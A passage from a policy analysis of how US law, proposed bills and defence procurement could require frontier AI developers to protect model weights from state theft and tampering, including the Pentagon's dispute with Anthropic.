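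Congress would first pass a law to prevent the theft, misuse and compromise of advanced models. The law would set out the structure, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. CAISI, which now works with companies voluntarily, would become an AI Safety and Security Institute with power to set requirements, check compliance and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions.

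Developers would then register through a secure website and report their training runs, including the estimated compute, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The regulator would place each developer in one of three tiers, using training compute as a rough measure of risk. The board would set the tier boundaries, so the numbers below are illustrations. The compute figures for the example models are Belfield's.

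| Tier | Training compute (operations) | Example model | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ | Larger than GPT-4 | Security plan that meets the baseline and defends against states; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) | Security plan that meets the baseline; yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Less than 10²³ | GPT-2 (2 × 10²¹) | Registration; baseline controls; the developer certifies its own compliance |

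The bottom tier looks too demanding. Its range has no lower limit, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls could roughly match SL3. Read literally, the proposal would require a small company training a GPT-2-sized model to have security that, by Thiergart's estimate, most frontier labs had not finished building as of May 2025. This conflicts with the study's principle that rules should fit a company's risk and resources. A statute would need a minimum size or a lighter baseline for small developers.

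Developers in the top two tiers would next examine the weaknesses in their computer systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and write a security plan for the regulator to assess. The baseline standards would be prescriptive, and the top tier would also have to meet outcome-based standards. The study's example of an outcome-based standard is to "prevent sophisticated nation-state actors from gaining unauthorized access to" model weights, copying them or tampering with them.

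Mitch and colleagues tie the outcome standards to SL3 and SL4 rather than SL5. A company could therefore satisfy a regulator who used this scale and still lose its weights to a state's top-priority operation. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of operation most, because he expects AI to become every intelligence agency's first priority. Even the strictest option in the study is thus one level short of the threat behind the most alarming arguments for a mandate. One practical reason to stop at SL4 is that companies may not yet be able to reach SL5.

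The gap between "prevent" and SL4 could also make it unclear whether a company had broken the law. If a state attack succeeded against a company that had met every SL4 requirement, the company would seem to have violated the duty to "prevent" such attacks despite complying with SL4. A legislator could avoid this by naming the class of attacker in the statute and requiring defences that are likely to stop it.

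After accepting a plan, the regulator would send inspectors to visit sites, interview employees, watch procedures such as incident response, and compare what they saw with the plan. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarise smaller ones every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

Specialists from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would also test the defences by simulating an adversary's attack on a lab's models and infrastructure. These agencies already offer such tests free to defence contractors. Government testers matter for a standard aimed at states because, as Nevo points out, commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques.

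A company that failed to meet the standard would first receive a plan for correcting the problem, with a deadline of, for example, 90 days for a moderate fault or 30 for a critical one. If it did not comply, it would face public disclosure of its failure and fines that rise with the seriousness of the violation. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could stop the company from training or releasing frontier models until it fixed the critical faults.

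Suspension answers the race argument better than a fine does, because a company that neglects security to save time would lose time. But the correction periods suit faults such as a missing software control, and are too short for rebuilding a data centre, which would take several years. Officials could adjust the deadlines at monthly meetings with the company, though the design allows no time for construction before the duties begin. A regulator might therefore have to choose between stopping frontier training for years and tolerating the violation.

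Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI highest of their four options for security and likely compliance, but also expect it to burden industry the most. These ratings are judgements, since no country has run such a regime for AI.

### The Senate bill of 2024

A bipartisan group of five senators, including Mitt Romney, came closer than most to writing a security mandate into law when it introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on 19 December 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

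S.5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. CISA, working with the NSA, NIST and the new office, would have written or chosen cybersecurity standards to protect "model weights and other sensitive information". Developers would have had to implement these external standards and report on their progress, whereas California and New York require developers to publish their own frameworks. But the bill did not specify which attackers the standards had to protect against, so the agencies could have chosen anything from SL2 to SL5.

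| | SAFE-AI | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models in three tiers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and accessible to US users, if general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields |
| Who writes the security standard | A strengthened CAISI | CISA, with the NSA, NIST and the new office |
| Attacker named | Sophisticated states, for the top tier | None |
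| How officials check | Inspections and government penetration tests | Developers' reports, with optional verification |
| Strongest measure against weak security | Halting training or release | Fines and court orders |

The bill's review process focused on what models could do. A developer would have notified the office before releasing a covered model and submitted the results of its tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could then have opened a review, and would have had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. Reviewers would have had to check that the developer complied with the whole act, including the security standards.

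Officials could have banned the release only if the model itself posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of those five kinds. An official might have argued that easily stolen weights create a cyber risk, but the review provisions weigh against that reading because the test was whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. A developer with poor security would probably still have been allowed to release an otherwise acceptable model.

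A company that broke the security standards would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could have asked a federal court to enforce them. Prison terms of up to ten years would have applied only to people who knowingly released a banned model. The maximum fine comes to $365 million a year, while Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the standard had required such a facility, a company could have paid the fine for decades and spent less than it would have on building one, so a court order would have been the more serious threat.

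Two drafting details weakened the bill's protection against theft. It covered models "accessible to users in the United States" but defined developers to include companies that had begun a training run, so it is unclear whether an unreleased model counted. The bill also set no deadline for the security standards, though it gave the office one year to issue standards for testing models. Companies cannot start building to a standard that does not exist, so any delay by the agencies would have added to the years that construction takes.

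## The case for pairing security duties with government help

Intelligence agencies know far more than companies do about which foreign services are targeting AI labs and how those services work. Governments also hold records that could reveal a job applicant's ties to such a service, and they employ hackers who can imitate a state attack more closely than commercial testers can. On this view, the law can fairly require companies to withstand state attackers only if the government provides this help.

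In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the project behind the SL5 draft. It doubts that anyone will reach SL5 on the present path before AI can automate AI research, and it calls for coordination among AI companies, data-centre providers and governments.

The strength of the argument depends on the security level. Belfield expects companies to need the intelligence agencies' help even at SL4, whereas Thiergart thinks only SL5 requires a joint effort. If she is right, government help at SL4 would mainly make a duty cheaper to meet. At SL5, a duty without help could punish companies for failing at something they cannot do alone.

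Mitch and colleagues give the most detailed account of what government help would involve. In 17 interviews between January and March 2025, they asked which security measures AI labs found hardest and what help only the government could offer. They present the resulting list as an alternative to regulation, for policymakers who think a mandate would cost too much. But most of this help could also accompany a mandate, and their SAFE-AI regime includes government penetration tests.

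### Intelligence about attackers

Mitch and colleagues sort threat information into three kinds. Strategic information covers whether a state is targeting AI models and how hard it is trying. Operational information covers the methods used in a particular campaign, and tactical information covers immediate clues, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using. One industry interviewee complained that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little that would help executives decide how much to spend. This is a serious gap for a duty to defend against states, because executives have to approve secure buildings and hardware years before an attack.

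Agencies can share some intelligence with people who lack security clearances by writing a "tearline", a version of a classified report that leaves out its sources and methods. In the study's example, intelligence agencies learn of a phishing campaign against AI labs and send a tearline to one lead agency, which passes it to the labs' security teams. The labs search their networks and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies, which then give more detail to the labs that found signs of the campaign.

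No single agency now plays that central role. Interviewees said the number of agencies contacting them caused confusion, and the information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. CAISI is one candidate for the role, though Mitch and colleagues think the NSA or CISA might handle intelligence better. They also want Congress to clarify that the legal protections for companies that share threat data cover AI labs. The law providing those protections was due to expire in September 2025.

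The federal government has set up many information-sharing platforms that industry hardly used. In a 2019 survey of security staff in North America and Britain, only 17 percent named industry sharing groups as their main source of threat information. This is weak evidence against such groups, since a secondary source can still be useful, but it suggests that AI labs would not automatically join a new platform. A legal duty could help, because a lead agency would receive incident reports from every covered developer instead of only those that volunteer.

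The companies have asked for this kind of help. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, Anthropic called for classified and unclassified channels and for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies". It also wanted faster security clearances and technical standards for confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data while a chip processes it. Mitch and colleagues cite OpenAI's submission for the proposal to make CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the companies' point of contact.

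The government has moved towards closer contact with frontier developers without imposing a security duty on them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with these developers.

### Clearances and vetting

A security clearance could do two jobs at an AI company, and they involve different numbers of people.

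Receiving intelligence is the smaller job. Only the leaders of the security team, and perhaps the executives who approve its budget, would need a clearance. They could learn more than a tearline contains, but they would have to read the material in secure rooms and could not share it freely with colleagues. A security chief might learn that a foreign intelligence service had compromised a supplier, then have to order engineers to replace the supplier's equipment without telling them why. Google already handles classified data, but newer labs may lack the necessary rooms and procedures.

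The larger job is vetting people who could copy or alter the weights. For this purpose, the background investigation for a security clearance matters more than the access to government secrets. Clearances normally go with government jobs or contracts, so Mitch and colleagues suggest extending them to AI researchers whose work the government considers to be in the national interest. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which manages federal clearances, would investigate each person and then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases for as long as the person held the clearance.

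Delay is one obstacle to clearing AI staff. Mitch and colleagues describe a substantial backlog at DCSA, though according to a news report they cite, it had fallen 24 percent by May 2025. Adding AI staff would lengthen the queue or push other applicants back. A duty to employ only cleared people in sensitive posts would therefore leave some posts empty through no fault of the company. Legislators could avoid this by starting the duty for each post only once the government had finished its investigation.

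Citizenship is a harder problem, because this kind of clearance is open only to US citizens. Mitch and colleagues warn that a clearance requirement could slow AI research, which relies heavily on foreign-born researchers. But foreign-born researchers who have become US citizens can apply, so figures for foreign-born staff overstate how many people the rule would exclude. The real number is hard to estimate because frontier developers do not routinely publish the citizenship of their staff.

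The loss would also depend on how many people needed access. Suppose 200 employees can reach a company's weights and 30 percent of them are foreign nationals. A citizens-only rule would remove 60 people from that work. If the company first cut the access list to 40, with the same proportion of foreign nationals, the rule would remove 12. Strong security calls for a short list anyway, but a short list works badly for algorithmic insights, which most researchers need to do their jobs.

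Mitch and colleagues describe two alternatives that stop short of a clearance.

| Method | What the government does | Who could be vetted | What the company learns | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigates the person, then keeps checking | US citizens only | Whether the person has a clearance | Backlog; loss of foreign researchers |
| Tailored investigation | Makes selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence | Possibly foreign nationals too | The risk the government found; the company decides what to do | Needs new legal powers and procedures |
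| Database check | Compares names with security databases | People seeking sensitive roles | Pass or fail for each category of concern | False matches; misses people with no record |

Chemical plants once had to use a version of the database check, which identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants. The check may not work as well against espionage, because a foreign intelligence service can choose a recruit whose name appears in no database. Mitch and colleagues add that vetting for terrorism and espionage may miss employees who are careless or tempted by money.

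A company could do more screening on its own, but the law limits what it may ask and how it may use the answers. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin. It also generally bars employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that reacted to Chinese espionage by rejecting every applicant born in China would probably break the law.

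These limits strengthen the case for combining duties with help, since a statute could authorise checks that a company may not lawfully make on its own. Nevo wants CISA and DCSA to develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive AI systems, and suggests exceptions to employment law where necessary. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. Wider screening powers would also affect people who had done nothing wrong, so Mitch and colleagues want clear guidelines for using, storing and protecting the data collected, and transparent criteria for deciding who may be employed.

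### Tests by government hackers

In a penetration test, or a longer "red team" exercise, friendly hackers attack an organisation to find its weaknesses. Some frontier developers already employ or hire such teams. Government teams can add classified knowledge of how particular states operate, and they can work for longer. One CISA team spent nearly 200 days testing a federal agency's defences during an eight-month assessment, whereas commercial engagements typically last two or three months. A patient attacker may stay hidden in a network for months, so a short test can miss weaknesses that matter most against states.

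Extending the service to AI labs would require more staff. Military red teams already face shortages and heavy demand, and government efficiency reviews in early 2025 shrank CISA's teams. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead exercises every quarter, using physical break-ins, deception of employees, and software flaws unknown to the software's makers. If five companies took part, the agencies would have to run 20 exercises a year. Any exercise as long as CISA's eight-month assessment would overlap with the next. The agencies might also hesitate to use their best secret flaws, because a company that noticed one could have it fixed.

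Companies have their own reasons to refuse government help. Mitch and colleagues expect them to worry about exposing trade secrets and customers' data, and about revealing faults that invite further government scrutiny. Events in June 2026 may have deepened that worry. The government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, then rescinded the controls at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

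Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, in which testers simulating an attack work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises build trust and teach the defenders what to look for, but they can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unaided, so they are better for preparing companies for a mandate than for proving compliance.

The NSA's current work with AI companies mainly concerns what their models can do, not how well the companies guard them. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency had taken a key role in the government's voluntary model tests, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

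### Writing the standard together

A company cannot easily comply with a standard that nobody has written down in enough detail. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security rules and guidance, including those of NIST and CISA. Several measures had no formal standard, including the four independent security layers in RAND's benchmark for SL4. If Congress simply required "SL4", companies and inspectors would have to work out for themselves what counts as an independent layer.

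They recommend that NIST fill the gaps through its usual process of public drafts and comments, with industry supplying much of the expertise. Some gaps need research first. New AI chips support confidential computing, for example, but nobody had used it at the scale of the largest planned data centres when the study appeared. The government could pay for trials or run them on its own computers.

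The usual process for writing standards is slow, and AI changes quickly. NIST has begun a pilot project called "Zero Drafts" to produce early versions faster, though a rushed draft may commit to a method before engineers know whether it is the best one. Companies lose little by helping to write strict voluntary guidance, but they have a financial reason to weaken rules that will bind them. NIST would therefore need enough in-house expertise to recognise when companies call a measure impractical only because it is expensive.

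### The NSA playbook

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed in 2025 that the NSA write security guidance for advanced AI. Their bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, imposed duties on the agency but not on AI companies. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA would have had to recommend protections for model weights and architectures, consult outside experts, visit facilities and assess the companies' security frameworks. It would also have sent Congress a report within 180 days and another a year later, each with a public version. According to MeriTalk, the guidance would have covered staff vetting, network access and counterintelligence.

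The bill had not passed by February 2026, but Congress had already enacted a shorter version of the idea through the annual defence act. Most federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT has passed this way, according to Lawfare. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The agency must identify vulnerabilities, including openings for sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain that would help a rival state most.

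Section 6601 names state attackers, which the main AI safety laws do not. But it leaves out the bill's facility visits and reports to Congress, and it sets no deadline. The NSA may publish the guidance at a classified level, so a lab without cleared staff might be unable to read it. Companies can choose whether to work with the agency and need not follow its advice.

Later bills would build on this. The House Intelligence Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would make the NSA's AI Security Center permanent in law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on sharing AI-related intelligence and on new functions for the centre.

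### A sprint to SL5

Nevo's plan for the Institute for Progress is the most ambitious proposal for government help. It calls for a two-to-three-year national programme that the White House would coordinate across the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies.

On the technical side, the NSA would share its methods for finding weaknesses in software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code without breaking it. The government would also release some of its previously undisclosed technology for detecting or preventing hardware tampering. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains for AI chips and software to find components that an adversary could interfere with.

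The largest part of the proposed help is construction. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that companies are unlikely to build one without government support. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small prototypes, followed by full-scale sites. The prototypes could run finished models but not carry out their main training. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be too important to leave in an ordinary data centre.

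The government would own these sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The maximum fine in S.5616 is too small to make a company build its own SL5 facility, but it might persuade a company to move its most dangerous model into one that taxpayers had already built.

Government ownership would also bring government conditions, which some companies would see as a step towards state control. For example, the House intelligence bill would withhold intelligence funding from national laboratories that did not restrict access by foreign nationals from designated countries. If Congress applied the same rule to AI facilities set up like national laboratories, some researchers could lose access to models they had helped develop.

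### Help without a duty

Others propose the same help without the duty. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives will produce adequate defences. They still recommend test attacks by intelligence-agency red teams, voluntary NIST frameworks, a centre for sharing threat information and new government research programmes. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also proposed an information-sharing centre and better intelligence on threats to AI, while giving regulation a smaller role.

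One argument for this approach is that companies may be more open with a government that cannot punish them. A lab that invites the NSA to attack its network wants the testers to find as much as possible. If the findings could lead to a fine or a halt to training, the lab's lawyers would want to limit the test. Voluntary help can also start sooner, since agencies can provide much of it before Congress agrees on a mandate.

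Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary collaboration low on both security and likely compliance, because it helps only in selected areas and only the companies that take part. If four of five companies with similar models accept help, a state that wants such a model can concentrate on the fifth. Outsiders may also be unable to judge what a voluntary arrangement achieves. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

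Whether government help can replace a legal duty depends partly on how much of the cost it covers. In the earlier illustration, a $400 million security measure was worth only $100 million to the company, so the company would buy it voluntarily if the government covered more than $300 million. Free tests and intelligence briefings would cover only a small part of a cost that size, while a government-built data centre might cover most of it. Subsidies are less practical when security slows research, because a company that fears falling behind its rivals may turn down even free security that delays its next model.

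A statute could keep some of the openness of voluntary testing by forbidding the regulator to punish a company for faults found in a government test, provided the company fixed them by a deadline. Nevo would already require companies to quickly fix the critical faults discovered during his exercises.

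## Using government contracts to impose security requirements

Governments buy AI, so they can refuse to buy from companies whose security is too weak. This is simpler to set up than a statutory mandate because procurement officials can write the requirement into a contract without Congress creating a regulator. A company that fails to meet the requirement loses the business. But a company that finds the terms too costly can decline them and sell to other customers.

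The US government already imposes security requirements on other suppliers through its contracts. A cloud provider that stops complying with FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, can lose its authorisation to serve agencies. Firms that handle classified information must also follow strict rules, but Mitch and colleagues point out that a firm that doesn't rely on government work can give up that business if the rules are too burdensome. An AI developer could do the same, so this approach would work only if the developer wanted government business enough to accept the requirements.

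### Section 1513

Congress applied the idea to AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

Section 1513 defines covered AI as an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, along with everything involved in developing and deploying it, including the source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods behind it. The section therefore covers algorithmic insights, which the FRONTIER Act omits, and it addresses tampering as well as theft. Its duties apply to any company that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such a system.

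The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, because these may interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the legal term for government systems that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence work, military command and weapons.

This benchmark is demanding, but it doesn't match a single level on RAND's scale. SL4 draws on federal rules for unclassified data and SL5 on rules for Top Secret intelligence, while national security systems range from those that hold no classified information to those that hold the most sensitive kind. The Pentagon could therefore set its top tier at SL4, SL5 or somewhere in between and claim to have followed the law.

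Other clauses could make the requirements more lenient. The Pentagon must, where practicable, tailor them narrowly to the technology and to the contractor's work with it. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A developer could use this test to resist the measures that matter most against states, such as isolated networks, since those would probably slow its researchers most.

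To make the standards binding, the Pentagon must amend its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or take similar action. As far as feasible, it must also build on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain sensitive government data. Using CMMC would save the Pentagon from creating a new assessment system. But officials would have to extend it to cover model weights, which usually belong to the developer, because CMMC protects government data on contractors' networks.

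### What the Pentagon has delivered

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract clauses. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the Pentagon had to give Congress only a status update, by 16 June 2026. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020, and the Pentagon did not finalise it until autumn 2025. If the AI clauses took as long, they would arrive in about 2031.

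On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review to reduce the burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The duty in Section 1513 remains, but the programme that would carry it out may change.

A companion provision covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems that addresses tampering, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It also required the Secretary to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on gaps in existing protection and any new powers the department needed. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish what it sends to Congress, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it met these deadlines.

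Some of the department's published AI rules cover other subjects. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction that took effect on 8 September limits which AI services the department's software teams may use, and requires those services to guarantee that they won't train public models on government data. Later guidance gives contracting officials standard language on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under that guidance, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a notice about an offending output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance shows the Pentagon can put AI terms into contracts quickly when the White House wants them.

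The defence act for fiscal year 2027 may add more requirements, but it is not yet law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiations were continuing on 1 December, and much of the pressure for new AI language concerned chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) calls the act's future uncertain.

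In July, Field (2026) compared the two versions of the bill in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. One provision would change the DFARS to stop contractors from disclosing government data or training commercial models on it. This would protect the Pentagon's information but not the model. A House provision would limit the use of some standard contract clauses for commercial products. Since frontier models are mostly commercial products, this could narrow the contracting route that Section 1513 relies on, depending on which clauses it covers.

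An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June addressed the subject more directly, calling for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems and the core insights behind them. Many filed amendments never become part of a bill.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, S. 5601, on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify the information every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security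 risk. An earlier Senate bill, S. 4656, also lists theft of weights among the incidents it covers for suppliers of frontier models.

S. 5601 would have more force than California's disclosure law because developers would have to reveal their defences to the Pentagon, which could refuse to buy from them. But the bill would not set a minimum level of security, so a Pentagon official could still sign a contract after learning that the developer was at SL2.

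### RAND's SecureAI scheme

Mitch and colleagues designed a version for the whole federal government, called SecureAI Authorization. Unlike their SAFE-AI mandate, it needs no new statute. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would add a clause to AI contracts. An enlarged FedRAMP office would decide which developers qualified.

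| Tier | Government data involved | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial data, such as staff records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Sensitive data such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure security data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data, for uses such as intelligence analysis | SL5 |

A developer would go through five steps to win and keep an authorisation:

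1. The FedRAMP office sets the tier from the planned use of the model and the sensitivity of the data.
2. The developer chooses an accredited outside assessor, who tests its security.
3. The developer submits a security plan showing how it meets the required controls.
4. The office grants the authorisation, and agencies can then contract for the model.
5. The developer scans for vulnerabilities, reports incidents and undergoes periodic audits. The authorisation lasts for a fixed period, such as two years, and a major change to the model triggers a new assessment.

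If a developer failed to correct a fault, the office could bar it from new federal work, revoke the authorisation and warn the agencies already using its models. The assessors would compete for the business of the companies they judge, a weakness Bullock also saw in Illinois's audits. Frequent assessments could also burden a developer that releases several major models a year.

SecureAI's tiers depend on the government data and decisions involved, whereas Section 1513 gives priority to the most capable systems. A developer could therefore sell its most powerful model to a personnel office with only SL3 security. The weights would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service as if the model were used to analyse Top Secret reports. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that developers might choose only the lower tiers, leaving much of the industry with weak protection.

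The high tier has the opposite problem. It would require SL5, while the outcome standards in SAFE-AI stop at SL4, so the voluntary scheme would be stricter at the top than the compulsory one. If no developer could reach SL5, agencies would have to do without frontier models for classified work or accept a lower standard. Pressure to adopt AI quickly would tempt them to accept the lower standard.

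Mitch and colleagues give SecureAI a medium rating for security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They expect officials to avoid strict terms because these would drive developers away. An agency that needs the best model may have less bargaining power than the company that makes it.

### The product and the training environment

A government contract can protect a model where agencies use it but leave it exposed on the systems where the developer trained it. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies already access some frontier models through approved cloud services. A developer can therefore sell to the government without applying the full set of security controls to its own development systems.

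The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, recently adopted a clause with a similarly limited reach. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause, effective from 19 October, applies when the government buys a language model and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause excludes certain internal systems that the contractor does not deliver to the government. It may improve the handling of agency records, but a spy could copy the weights from a training cluster without touching those records.

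Section 1513 goes further, because its definition includes the components used in development. But the definition excludes models that the Pentagon has not acquired, so the contract clauses might not cover a new model that a developer is still training or uses only internally. Aschenbrenner worries most about such models if they can do AI research. SecureAI has the same gap, since authorisation starts with a planned government use.

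The framework could also fail to cover every copy of the weights. Suppose a developer keeps one copy in an isolated facility for the Pentagon and runs another on ordinary servers for commercial customers. A thief would need to steal only the commercial copy. The statutory definition covers the weights, which supports a duty to guard every copy, but the instruction to tailor requirements narrowly could support a duty to guard only the Pentagon's. The officials who write the framework will have to choose between these two duties, and their choice could matter more than the level of security they set.

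### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading American AI developers, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*.

Even the full $200 million is small next to these companies' revenue. If the Pentagon spent it all in one year, it would equal 1 percent of a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion, which is a low figure for the industry's leaders in 2026. At $50 billion, it would equal 0.4 percent.

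In the earlier illustration, a $400 million security measure cost the company $300 million more than it stood to gain. A $200 million contract with a 30% profit margin would close $60 million of that gap, and closing all of it would take $1 billion in contracts. Contracts could more easily justify the cheaper controls of SL2 and SL3 than those of SL4, and they would fall far short of justifying SL5 facilities, which Nevo estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars.

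But the government has more influence than its direct awards suggest. Defence contractors also buy AI, and they may avoid a model they can't use in Pentagon work. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's rules to shape security standards in the wider market. A developer may also value the reputation that comes with approval for sensitive work. The best evidence on these indirect effects comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although it was not about security against theft.

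### What happened when Anthropic refused terms

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in use on classified military systems, refused a demand from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to remove its restrictions on using them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera, says that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology in their Pentagon work.

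Officials had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic could manipulate the software, partly because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

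On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

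The case weakens the claim that a company may simply decline. Anthropic lost its sales to the Pentagon, and the designation also restricted its sales to other contractors. The company estimates its losses at billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed this. If the figure is right, the government's influence over a developer is at least ten times what the $200 million ceiling suggests.

Yet Anthropic did not give in, and on 19 November, with the exclusion still in force, it raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost of news coverage, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC the next day that the company remained a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. It also reports that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

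Anthropic refused over limits on how the military could use its models. A company asked to protect its own weights might find a refusal harder to justify to the public, and agreeing would give its property some protection. Cost would be a more likely reason to refuse, but a developer might negotiate over it instead of rejecting the contract.

The ruling could also help officials who want stronger security. A foreign intelligence service that got into a developer's training systems might manipulate a model too, so the Pentagon could try to treat weak security as a supply chain risk. This argument would apply better to tampering than to theft, and the Pentagon would lose it if the full court limited the law to hostile foreign suppliers, as Anthropic wants.

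However, excluding a developer from Pentagon contracts also frees it from the security requirements in those contracts, because Section 1513 binds only companies with Pentagon agreements. The developer's weights remain as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as before.

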